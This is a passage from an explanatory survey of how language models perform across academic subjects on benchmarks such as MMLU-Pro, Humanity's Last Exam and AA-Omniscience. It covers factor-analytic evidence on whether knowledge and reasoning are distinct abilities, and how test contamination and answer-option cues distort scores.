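Mathematics and physics had moved ahead of history and law. But Gemini did better in psychology than in mathematics, with an uncorrected 77.2% against 72.8%, and slightly worse in engineering (48.7%) than in law (50.8%). Whether a subject required calculation was therefore no longer a reliable guide to how well a model would do.

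The change in questions exaggerates the reversal. MMLU-Pro excludes the MMLU questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. This removed many easy recall questions, so Gemini's lower history score does not mean it knew less history than Gopher.

### Exams that are nearly solved

By September 2026, overall scores on MMLU-Pro were so high that they left little room for differences between subjects. The *MMLU Pro* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first with 92.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 91.6% and Claude Fable 5 with 91.5%. Law scores must have risen a great deal too, because if Fable 5.1 had still scored 50.8% on the 1,101 law questions, law alone would have accounted for 542 of its roughly 917 errors.

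Vals AI has since archived the test. On Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* leaderboard, the top three scores are within 0.3 points of each other, which is about the standard error of a single score. MMLU-Pro therefore no longer separates the strongest models. Neither does MMLU, on which models had passed 90% by early 2025.

SuperGPQA is broader, with 26,529 graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines and an average of 9.67 options per question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SuperGPQA* page lists results for 49 models, led by DeepSeek-R1 with 61.8% and OpenAI's o1 with 60.2%. o3-mini scored only 55.2%, although it was stronger than o1 on competition mathematics. The lower score fits o3-mini's poor recall of facts, since graduate-level questions in so many fields require a lot of specialised knowledge. These models date from early 2025, so the scores don't show whether SuperGPQA still separates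 the strongest models of late 2026.

SuperGPQA also covers so many disciplines that it is hard to rank them individually. Each has 93 questions on average, so a model that scores 62% has a standard error of about 5 points in a typical discipline. Two disciplines could differ by more than 10 points by chance. Scores for broader groups are more reliable. *Thomson* (2026), which uses the law questions to evaluate models, counts 656 of them, enough for a standard error of about 2 points.

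*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be difficult for models that had nearly solved MMLU. The strongest models gained 30 percentage points on it in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Mathematics strongly affects the overall score. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that 976 of the 2,158 questions without images, or 45%, are in mathematics, compared with 193 in the humanities and social sciences. A model that improved by 40 points in mathematics and not at all elsewhere would gain 18 points on the questions without images.

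HLE-Diamond, a newer version of the exam, separates the two kinds of question more directly. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created the exam, selected and corrected 1,000 questions and divided them into 500 that mainly test reasoning and 500 that mainly test knowledge, so a model can get a separate score for each.

### Entrance exams give different orders

The order of subjects depends a lot on the questions, as exams written for people show. *BLUEX v2* (2026) reports the marks of 21 models on open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models averaged 8.52 in philosophy, 8.22 in biology, 7.70 in chemistry and 7.29 in mathematics, the lowest of all subjects. Physics was also near the bottom, while the humanities were near the top. The order is much the same as in 2021, but the gaps are far smaller.

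*LiveK12Bench* (2026) covers high school exams in four subjects and gives almost the opposite result for the sciences. All the models it tested did worse in chemistry and biology than in mathematics and physics. They included Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest accuracy in most subjects.

Differences in marking may explain some of the disagreement. A fluent philosophy answer can earn most of the marks even if it misses a point, whereas a mistake in a calculation may make everything after it wrong. An 8.5 in philosophy and a 7.3 in mathematics therefore don't necessarily mean that the models are better at philosophy. The Brazilian figures are also averages over 21 models, and weaker models may struggle with mathematics that the strongest can do easily.

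### Obscure facts in six domains

AA-Omniscience tests almost nothing but factual recall. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, designed it to cover knowledge that people use at work. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. For one question, the model must give the heating value of a type of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place (24.8).

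Models answer without search or other tools, and their instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then classifies each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Three measures follow from these counts:

- accuracy = correct / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / all questions not answered correctly
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

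If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 100 wrong, and declines the other 300, its accuracy is 60%, its hallucination rate is 25% and its net score is 50. If it guesses on those 300 instead and gets them all wrong, its accuracy stays at 60%, but its hallucination rate rises to 100% and its net score falls to 20.

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the original with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The table combines the paper's results from November 2025 with those on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page on November 1, 2026. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the other two in the row.

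| Model | Test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original, 2025 | 16% | 26% | −6* |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original, 2025 | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original, 2025 | 39% | 81% | −10* |
| Grok 4 | Original, 2025 | 39% | 64% | 0* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Version 1.1, 2026 | 59%* | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Version 1.1, 2026 | 68% | 69%* | 46 |

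The highest accuracy rose from 39% to 68% in a year. The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark and are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so the rise probably understates the progress. Li had found almost no improvement in recall of rare facts among open models of the same size. Both results can be true if the leading developers built larger models, though they don't publish the sizes.

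Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 5% for Gemini. Gemini's accuracy may be lower partly because it declined questions it could have answered. Ranking by accuracy therefore favors models that guess, even though the questions are not multiple choice.

No model led in every domain in 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. But Jackson and colleagues rescaled the scores within each domain, so the scores can't be used to tell whether law was harder than health. They also removed questions that the models found too easy, which would narrow any natural difference in difficulty between domains.

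### Law that depends on place and date

A model can know the general principles of law and still fail a question that depends on a particular country's rules. In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a test of Taiwanese law, nearly all models did well on constitutional law and worse on administrative law, which has many obscure statutes that are often amended. GPT-4o and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored within 3 points of each other on the multiple-choice questions, but Qwen answered more than twice as many open-ended questions correctly.

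Administrative law was also among the weakest areas in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On 305 four-option questions, average accuracy was 81% in labour law, 80% in tax law and 79% in civil law, but 71% in both administrative and procedural law. With so few questions, these gaps of 8 to 10 points could be partly luck. Overall scores varied more between models, from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

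These results fit the long-tail explanation of missing knowledge, since textbooks and news reports discuss a country's constitution far more often than its rules on permits. But models are not always weak on local knowledge. In the Brazilian exams, questions that required knowledge of Brazil averaged 8.30, higher than chemistry or mathematics, though there were only 122 such questions.

Legal rules also change. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) compares how accurately models decide cases under the current version of a law and cases under an older version. All nine model configurations in the main test got more than 70% of the new-law cases right but less than 25% of the old-law cases. The newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models also did worse on the old-law cases.

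GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on old-law cases with more reasoning, scoring 40.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 32.9% at its highest. Even correct reasoning will lead to the wrong verdict if it starts from the wrong version of the law. The low scores could mean that the models never stored the older rule, or that they stored it but retrieved the more familiar one.

Giving a model the text helps separate these problems from a failure to apply the rule. *NitiBench+* (2026) covers 17 areas of Thai law, including some provisions that have since been repealed. Among 33 models with a search tool, the average score varied little by area, from 4.11 in public personnel law to 4.86 in natural resources and licensing, on what appears to be a ten-point scale. Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 7.16 and 8.17 in every area. The search tool lowered some models' scores, so a model with access to legal texts may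 still fail to find or use the right one.

### Images, answer keys and long calculations

A low score can also come from how an exam presents its questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports tests of four models on exams in electrical and computer engineering. The lowest scores were in electronics, where every question includes a figure. Grok 4 scored 57.9% there and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.6%. In data structures and algorithm design, where only 3 of 39 questions have figures, all four models scored between 80% and 87%.

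Every electronics question has a figure, so we cannot tell from the subject's score alone whether the models misunderstood circuits or misread the diagrams. Other tests suggest that models are weak at reading images. They averaged 7.79 on the Brazilian exams' image questions, the second-lowest score among six skill categories. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models involved visual perception. Extra reasoning helped much less with these tasks than with text.

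HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with an image, and Artificial Analysis counts these in the score even for models that cannot accept images and so receive only the text. Such a model would score 72.8% if it answered all 728 text questions correctly, and could score higher only by answering image questions without seeing the images.

Faulty answer keys can lower scores too, and they affect subjects unequally. *HLE-Verified* (2026) examines questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. Reviewers could confirm the answers to about 60% of these questions in mathematics, but fewer than 30% in physics, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Most of the unconfirmed answers in those last three fields were uncertain rather than clearly wrong. A low humanities score on the original exam is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge.

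Long calculations remain a separate difficulty, at least at research level. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, and models can run code while working on them. When the test was introduced, seven leading models solved 30 of the problems in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis now uses the other 40 to compare the strongest models. These problems require physics knowledge as well as long reasoning, but they show that weak recall of isolated facts is not the only limit on current models.

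### What more parameters still buy

By 2026, some small models could match much larger ones on a broad set of tests. Willison (2026) reports that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in August. That was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro that has 1.7 trillion, about 63 times as many as Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, so the gap in computation per token is much smaller than the gap in total size.

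Two models can have nearly equal index scores but differ widely in factual recall. In the version of the index that Artificial Analysis used in late 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total. If a small model recalled 20 percentage points fewer facts than a large one, it would lose only 2 index points, which it could make up with slightly better coding. The August version may have used different weights.

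Larger open models were clearly more accurate on AA-Omniscience in 2025, but they did not consistently hallucinate less. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a better net score than larger Kimi K2 models because it guessed less often. More parameters evidently improved recall, while whether a model answered or declined depended more on training.

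Comparisons within one developer's range also suggest that larger models recall more. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, answered 16% of the questions correctly, while Claude 4.1 Opus, one of its large models, answered 36%. Anthropic does not publish their sizes, and they belong to slightly different generations. Alibaba publishes the sizes of its Qwen3.5 models, and the larger ones also did better on the knowledge test in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*.

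School subjects that need calculation seem to require fewer parameters. On the teacher-licensing exams, a small Qwen model outscored a much larger, older one in mathematics but fell well behind the best model in Indian language arts.

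## Are knowledge and reasoning two abilities or one?

Larger models gain most in subjects that depend on recall, while mathematical text and reinforcement learning mainly raise mathematics scores. This suggests that recall and reasoning are separate abilities. Yet models that do well in one field usually do well in others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 15 benchmarks rank models, using rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding.

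### How factor analysis works

The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people in 1904. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" explains this.

Factor analysis can test such a proposal. It identifies a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many tests. A test's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two. If the tests have only one factor in common, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Suppose tests of history, geometry and algebra have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. History should then correlate with geometry at 0.72 and with algebra at 0.63, and geometry should correlate with algebra at 0.56. If geometry and algebra instead correlated at 0.75, it would take a second, mathematical factor to account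 for the excess.

Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among models. This sum is called the first component. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, it captures a share of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. That share is 25% for four uncorrelated tests and 92.5% for four tests that correlate at 0.9.

The first factor or component usually captures most of the variation in language models' test scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it captured 90% for 19 models on five tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, compared with a typical 40–60% in people. Krakauer cites about 66% for the 591 models in Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of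 LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

The first component captures a smaller share of the variation when the tests are more diverse. It captures about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which includes tests of computer use and vision. A second component is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on it are good at long practical tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The second-largest difference among these models is therefore not a division between recall and reasoning.

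Part of the agreement between tests comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each test, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models that scored above the average for their release date in one subject therefore usually did so in the others.

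### Item response theory

Factor analyses of benchmarks often start from total scores. Item response theory starts from the answers to individual questions, so it can take account of how hard and how informative each question is. A common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones.

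Suppose a question has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, a model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance, and a model with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the last two chances would be 62% and 38%, so a correct answer would be much weaker evidence of the model's ability. Researchers can also allow for guessing on four-option questions by starting the curve at 25% instead of zero.

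The abilities and difficulties aren't known in advance, so a computer program searches for the values that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers. Epoch AI uses similar curves to combine dozens of benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. Researchers can also assign each model two ability scores, let each question depend on one of them, and estimate how closely the two abilities correlate.

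### The MMLU audit

Paquin and Jain applied this method to all 14,042 MMLU questions, using answers from 1,000 open models with between 3.2 million and more than 180 billion parameters. In their analysis, STEM questions depended on one ability and all other questions on another. The two abilities correlated at 0.965 across models. A simpler check, which compared equal numbers of STEM and non-STEM questions and corrected for luck, gave a correlation of 0.977.

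These figures are close to 1, but the version with two abilities was better at predicting answers that Paquin and Jain had held back. The difference between the abilities was small for most models. When the researchers put both on a common scale, 83.5% of models were within about a quarter of a standard deviation of equal ability. A few were much stronger in STEM, including Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which was stronger by 0.88 standard deviations.

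The correlation is so high partly because the models differ so much in overall ability. If their shared ability varied only a third as much and everything else stayed the same, a correlation of 0.965 would fall to about 0.75. Many of the 1,000 models are also closely related, since they cover only 50 combinations of family and size.

STEM and non-STEM subjects are also poor stand-ins for reasoning and recall, because each group requires both. A high correlation between the groups therefore can't show that recall and reasoning are the same ability.

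Paquin and Jain also claim that MMLU's overall score primarily measures the retrieval of facts. Their evidence for this is weak:

- **Most questions are outside STEM.** About 78% are, but these include professional law, moral scenarios and formal logic. And if the two abilities correlate at 0.965, the overall score measures both almost equally well.
- **The wording of questions says little about their difficulty.** The researchers measured nine features of each question's text, such as the length of its chain of operations and its share of names. Together, these explained only 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. A program that represented the full text of each question and its options as numbers explained about 13%. The nine features are therefore a poor guide to which questions require reasoning.
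- **The overall ranking differs from the STEM ranking.** Of the 50 best models overall, 11 (22%) were not among the 50 best in STEM. But when the researchers used random groups of 19 subjects instead of the STEM subjects, the figure was 22.4%. Any group of that many subjects would evidently have changed the ranking about as much.

Paquin and Jain accept that the 22% figure is not independent evidence of two abilities. The experiment with hints is better evidence that parts of MMLU depend on recall. In the social sciences, supplying facts removed far more errors than supplying plans.

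### What remains after general ability

Another approach is to estimate what all the tests have in common, then check whether what remains in each test improves with model size. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) does this with more than 4,000 models and six tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. It uses a bifactor model, in which each question depends on a general ability and on a second factor specific to its test. The specific factors are uncorrelated with general ability and with each other.

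The researchers then estimated how much each factor changes when a model has ten times as many parameters, controlling for how developers tuned the model and who submitted it. This slope is in units of roughly one standard deviation. Its reliability is slope²/(slope² + variance of the slope), which is close to 1 if the slope hardly changes between samples of questions.

| Factor | Change per tenfold increase in parameters | Reliability |
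|---|---|---|
| General ability | +1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional subjects) | +0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH, level 5 (competition problems) | +0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA (graduate science questions) | +0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR (puzzles told as stories) | +0.04 | 0.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied logic and language tasks) | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

General ability rose strongly with model size. The MMLU-Pro factor also rose, while the GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard factors barely changed. Hardy and colleagues conclude that increasing size improves knowledge beyond its effect on general ability but brings diminishing returns for complex reasoning.

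Larger models can still do better on GPQA, because controlling for general ability removes everything that GPQA shares with the other tests, which is probably most of what a model needs to answer its questions. Suppose general ability has a weight of 1 and the test's own factor has a weight of 0.5 for both a GPQA question and an MMLU-Pro question, and a small model has a 27% chance of answering each correctly. With ten times as many parameters, general ability alone adds 1.05 to the number inside the formula. The GPQA factor adds only 0.5 × 0.07, or about 0.04, but the chance of a correct answer still rises to 52%. For the MMLU-Pro question, the specific factor adds 0.26 and the chance rises to 58%.

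General ability may consist largely of reasoning here. MATH, GPQA, MuSR and BIG-Bench Hard all require reasoning, so any reasoning skill they share counts as general ability. Their own factors changed little with size, which means only that larger models gained little in whatever is specific to each test. MMLU-Pro covers many more subjects than the others, so its own factor may reflect breadth of knowledge. That would fit the evidence that larger models store more facts, but the estimate varied a lot between samples of questions. GPQA also requires specialised knowledge, but its factor hardly rose, perhaps because the questions were so hard for most of these open models that no trend could appear.

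Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the effect of size instead of general ability. The average correlation across 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained some of the agreement but far from all of it. Kearns also reports that one analysis found a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation, while another that included size found two factors with 41% and 36%. But the second analysis also put the scores on a logistic scale, and a version of it without size produced almost the same two factors, with 41% and 37%. The split must therefore have come mainly from the logistic scale.

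Krakauer looked at what remained after removing the first component from the five tests. MATH and GPQA still correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and programming (0.53), while MMLU belonged to neither pair. Most of the other correlations turned negative, and the average was −0.24. An average close to −0.25 is expected, because removing a nearly equal mixture of five scores leaves remainders that add up to about zero. The two pairs are more interesting because they separate one kind of reasoning from another. But the correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from 0.92 in one group of eight models to 0.13 in the next group of seven, so it may not be a lasting feature of language models.

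### Earlier attempts to fit separate skills

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The researchers interpret the second component as reasoning because it emphasises mathematics and code. Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But compute combines parameters and training tokens, so this result can't show whether one skill benefits more from model size and another from training data.

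Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, kept the two inputs separate. They assumed that a few hidden skills determine a model's scores on 12 benchmarks and that each skill follows the formula

skill = family's level + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ log s log t

where s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. The family's level covers anything else that its models share, such as the quality of their training text. The last term allows the value of more text to depend on the model's size.

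The skill labelled "Reasoning" depended mainly on model size and only slightly on training tokens, while "Knowledge" depended strongly on both. This seems to contradict both *AI Cartography*, where the reasoning tests' own factors barely rose with model size, and the separate finding that mathematics scores depend more on training text than on parameters.

Much of the conflict between *Sloth* and *AI Cartography* comes from the names of the skills. In *Sloth*, "Reasoning" includes MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA along with mathematics and logic, so it resembles the general ability in *AI Cartography*. "Knowledge" consists of school science and two tests of common sense. Maia Polo and colleagues call these names their own subjective interpretation. The data also don't determine the skills uniquely, because researchers can often recombine the factors (a step called rotation) into different skills that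 fit the scores equally well.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides the skills differently again, fitting four skills to the scores of AI models and people. It places difficult science questions and research-level mathematics under one skill and abstract visual puzzles under another. This groups knowledge with mathematical reasoning and separates both from reasoning about visual puzzles. The result depends heavily on assumptions, because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Repeated runs produced different skills until the researchers assumed, for example, that experts do at least as well as generalists and that new models usually improve on their predecessors.

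### Evidence from inside the network

Because test scores alone leave many questions unanswered, researchers have also studied models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues recorded this activity in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters just before the models answered multiple-choice questions. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct option from the activity. The questions came from four tests. SciQ and BioMixQA mainly require knowledge of science and biomedicine, while LogiQA and MathQA mainly require reasoning.

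On the knowledge tests, the probes became more accurate in the middle and later layers. In two of the three models, they did little better on the reasoning tests than always choosing the most common answer letter. In the third, a Qwen model, they beat that baseline by 69 percentage points on SciQ, 22 on BioMixQA, 18 on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA, so most of that model's contrast between knowledge and reasoning came from SciQ.

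The two groups of tests had different instructions, which might have caused the gap between them, but the gap remained when Wang and colleagues ran every test with both sets of instructions. The 24 tests also varied in how many internal values were close to zero in the lower layers, but adding the same ending to every question changed this ranking considerably. Knowledge and reasoning tests did not differ significantly on this measure, with or without that ending.

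The probe results fit the evidence on written steps, since a model may retrieve a fact before it writes anything but often has to work through a longer problem before answering. This difference doesn't require separate parts of the network for knowledge and reasoning. Earlier studies linked many facts to the lower and middle layers and some arithmetic to the upper ones, but Wang and colleagues regard this as partial specialisation. They did not disable or alter any layers, so their results can't show which parts of a model cause it to recall or to reason.

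### Why scores can agree even if the abilities differ

Scores in two subjects can rise together across models even if the subjects depend on different abilities, because developers usually improve several things at once. A new model tends to have more parameters, more training text and better text than the one before. Changing only one of these could raise one score without raising the other.

To take invented numbers, suppose each tenfold increase in parameters adds 15 points to a knowledge score and 5 to a reasoning score, while each tenfold increase in training tokens adds 10 points to knowledge and 15 to reasoning.

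| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 100 billion | 30 | 20 |
| B | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 55 | 40 |
| C | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 80 | 60 |
| D | 10 billion | 100 billion | 45 | 25 |
| E | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 40 | 35 |

Parameters and text increase together across models A, B and C, and their two scores have a correlation of 1. Reasoning rises 20 points for every 25 points in knowledge, as if a single ability determined both. Model D has more parameters than A but the same amount of text, and it gains three times as much in knowledge as in reasoning. Model E has more text than A but the same number of parameters, and it gains more in reasoning than in knowledge. If there were one ability, both changes would raise the two scores in the same proportion. Yet the correlation across all five models is 0.95, so a correlation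 like the 0.965 for MMLU is compatible with two abilities that respond differently to size and data.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on very different tasks. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do everything.

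Controlled experiments provide evidence that knowledge and reasoning are not a single ability, because the same change to a model can affect them differently. Removing mathematical text from the training data lowered scores on competition mathematics but not the MMLU average. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model kept improving quiz scores, while arithmetic eventually got worse.

Recall and reasoning still overlap a great deal, since both depend on understanding the question and both can improve with size. But they may have diverged more as developers adopted reinforcement learning for mathematics and code. Krakauer applied principal component analysis to four tests in successive groups of models. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four from the period when reasoning models appeared.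 The last figure is weak evidence because four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so even unrelated tests would produce a large first component.

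## Can an exam score show that a model reasons?

By 2026 the strongest models scored above 90% on MMLU-Pro, which many researchers class as a reasoning test. Concluding from such a score that a model reasons well takes several premises:

- The questions require reasoning, so recall alone would not be enough to answer them.
- The model did not see the questions, or close copies of them, during training.
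- The options do not give away which of them is right.
- The answer key is correct.
- The model would do about as well if someone changed the wording or the numbers.

If one of these premises is false, a model can score well with little reasoning, or score badly although it reasons well.

### One score, several explanations

Suppose every question in an exam has four options and requires one fact and one step of inference. A model knows the fact 60% of the time, makes the step correctly 90% of the time, and guesses whenever either one fails. It works out 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the answers and guesses a quarter of the other 46% correctly, for a score of 65.5%. A model that knows the fact 90% of the time and makes the step correctly 60% of the time would get the same score, as would a model that cannot reason but has memorized the answers to 54% of the questions and guesses the rest.

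A longer exam would measure the 65.5% more precisely but would not show which model produced it. Scores from many models also help little if the models' abilities rise together, as the STEM and non-STEM scores did in the MMLU audit.

The examiner can tell the three models apart by testing them again with the fact supplied. The model that is good at inference then rises to 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 92.5%, the one that is good at recall rises to only 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 70%, and the one that has memorized answers stays at 65.5%.

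The example assumes that a model guesses at random when it fails a step. In a well-designed exam, a failed step often leads to a tempting wrong option, such as 9 seconds in the falling-stone question. The first two models would then score 64% and 56.5%, but other combinations of knowledge and reasoning would still produce equal scores.

### Questions the model has seen before

A test is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training text. One way to detect this is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from a language model.

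The new problems were no harder than those in GSM8K. On average, 14 people solved 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Other people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance.

The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop. With over a thousand problems in each set, a drop of 8 points is about four standard errors, but a drop of one or two points could be luck.

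If a model scores lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, some of its GSM8K score came from familiarity with those problems, but it may still be able to reason. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. A model that shows no drop may still have seen GSM8K, because a model that can solve such problems anyway would do equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues think this happened with Mistral Large, the only Mistral model without signs of contamination, since the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training text for just one model.

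*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a newer test to detect when models recite exam questions from memory. The test gives four pretrained models a few solved examples and a test question, then lets them keep writing after they answer. It counts another test question as leaked only if the model writes it out in full, with its options and correct answer. After answering one abstract algebra question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the next three MMLU questions in order.

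| Share of test questions leaked | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
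| *Average score on 20 tests* | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| *Average with leaked questions counted as wrong* | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when every leaked question counts as wrong, but this adjustment is severe. Its GSM8K score drops from 91.2% to 17.2%, and because 80.1% of the problems were leaked, the highest score it could have got was 19.9%. It therefore solved about 86% of the problems it had not recited, compared with 92% of those it had. It may also have memorized some problems that it didn't recite perfectly. ERNIE's GSM8K score is poor evidence of reasoning, but the recitation doesn't prove that the model can't do school arithmetic.

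Developers of closed models rarely share their training text or pretrained versions, so the evidence about these models is less direct. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to reconstruct a question's wrong options, whose exact wording nobody can deduce from the question. All three succeeded more often with existing exams than with newly generated ones, which suggests that they had seen some of the public questions.

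Memorizing a question also doesn't seem to teach a model much about similar ones. *Hubble* (2025) added test questions to the training text, and the models did not carry over what they had learned to slightly changed versions of those questions.

### Answering without the question

A model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, where guessing gives about 10%, it scored 41% and 34%.

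MMLU-Pro uses ten options to make guessing harder. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the added wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by a language model are easier to tell apart from the right answer. If models use this difference to choose answers, a correction for guessing that assumes ten equally plausible options removes too few points.

These figures measure how much information the answer options contain, but a model taking the exam normally may not use that information. Without the special training, the same Qwen model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

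Picking the right option without seeing the question can also take some reasoning. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow trick, or because it infers that the question is about recycling.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, looked for both strategies in 12 models. All of them scored well above chance without seeing the questions, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science test. The researchers also read a sample of the models' written reasoning. On MMLU, when a model tried to guess the missing question, it succeeded in 77% of the cases where it chose the right option and 13% of those where it chose a wrong one. The models may have remembered some of the questions,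 although none of their guesses matched the original wording exactly.

The problem varies by exam. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that the options in the four-option questions of LEXam, a law exam, give no clue to the correct answer, because of how the examiners wrote them.

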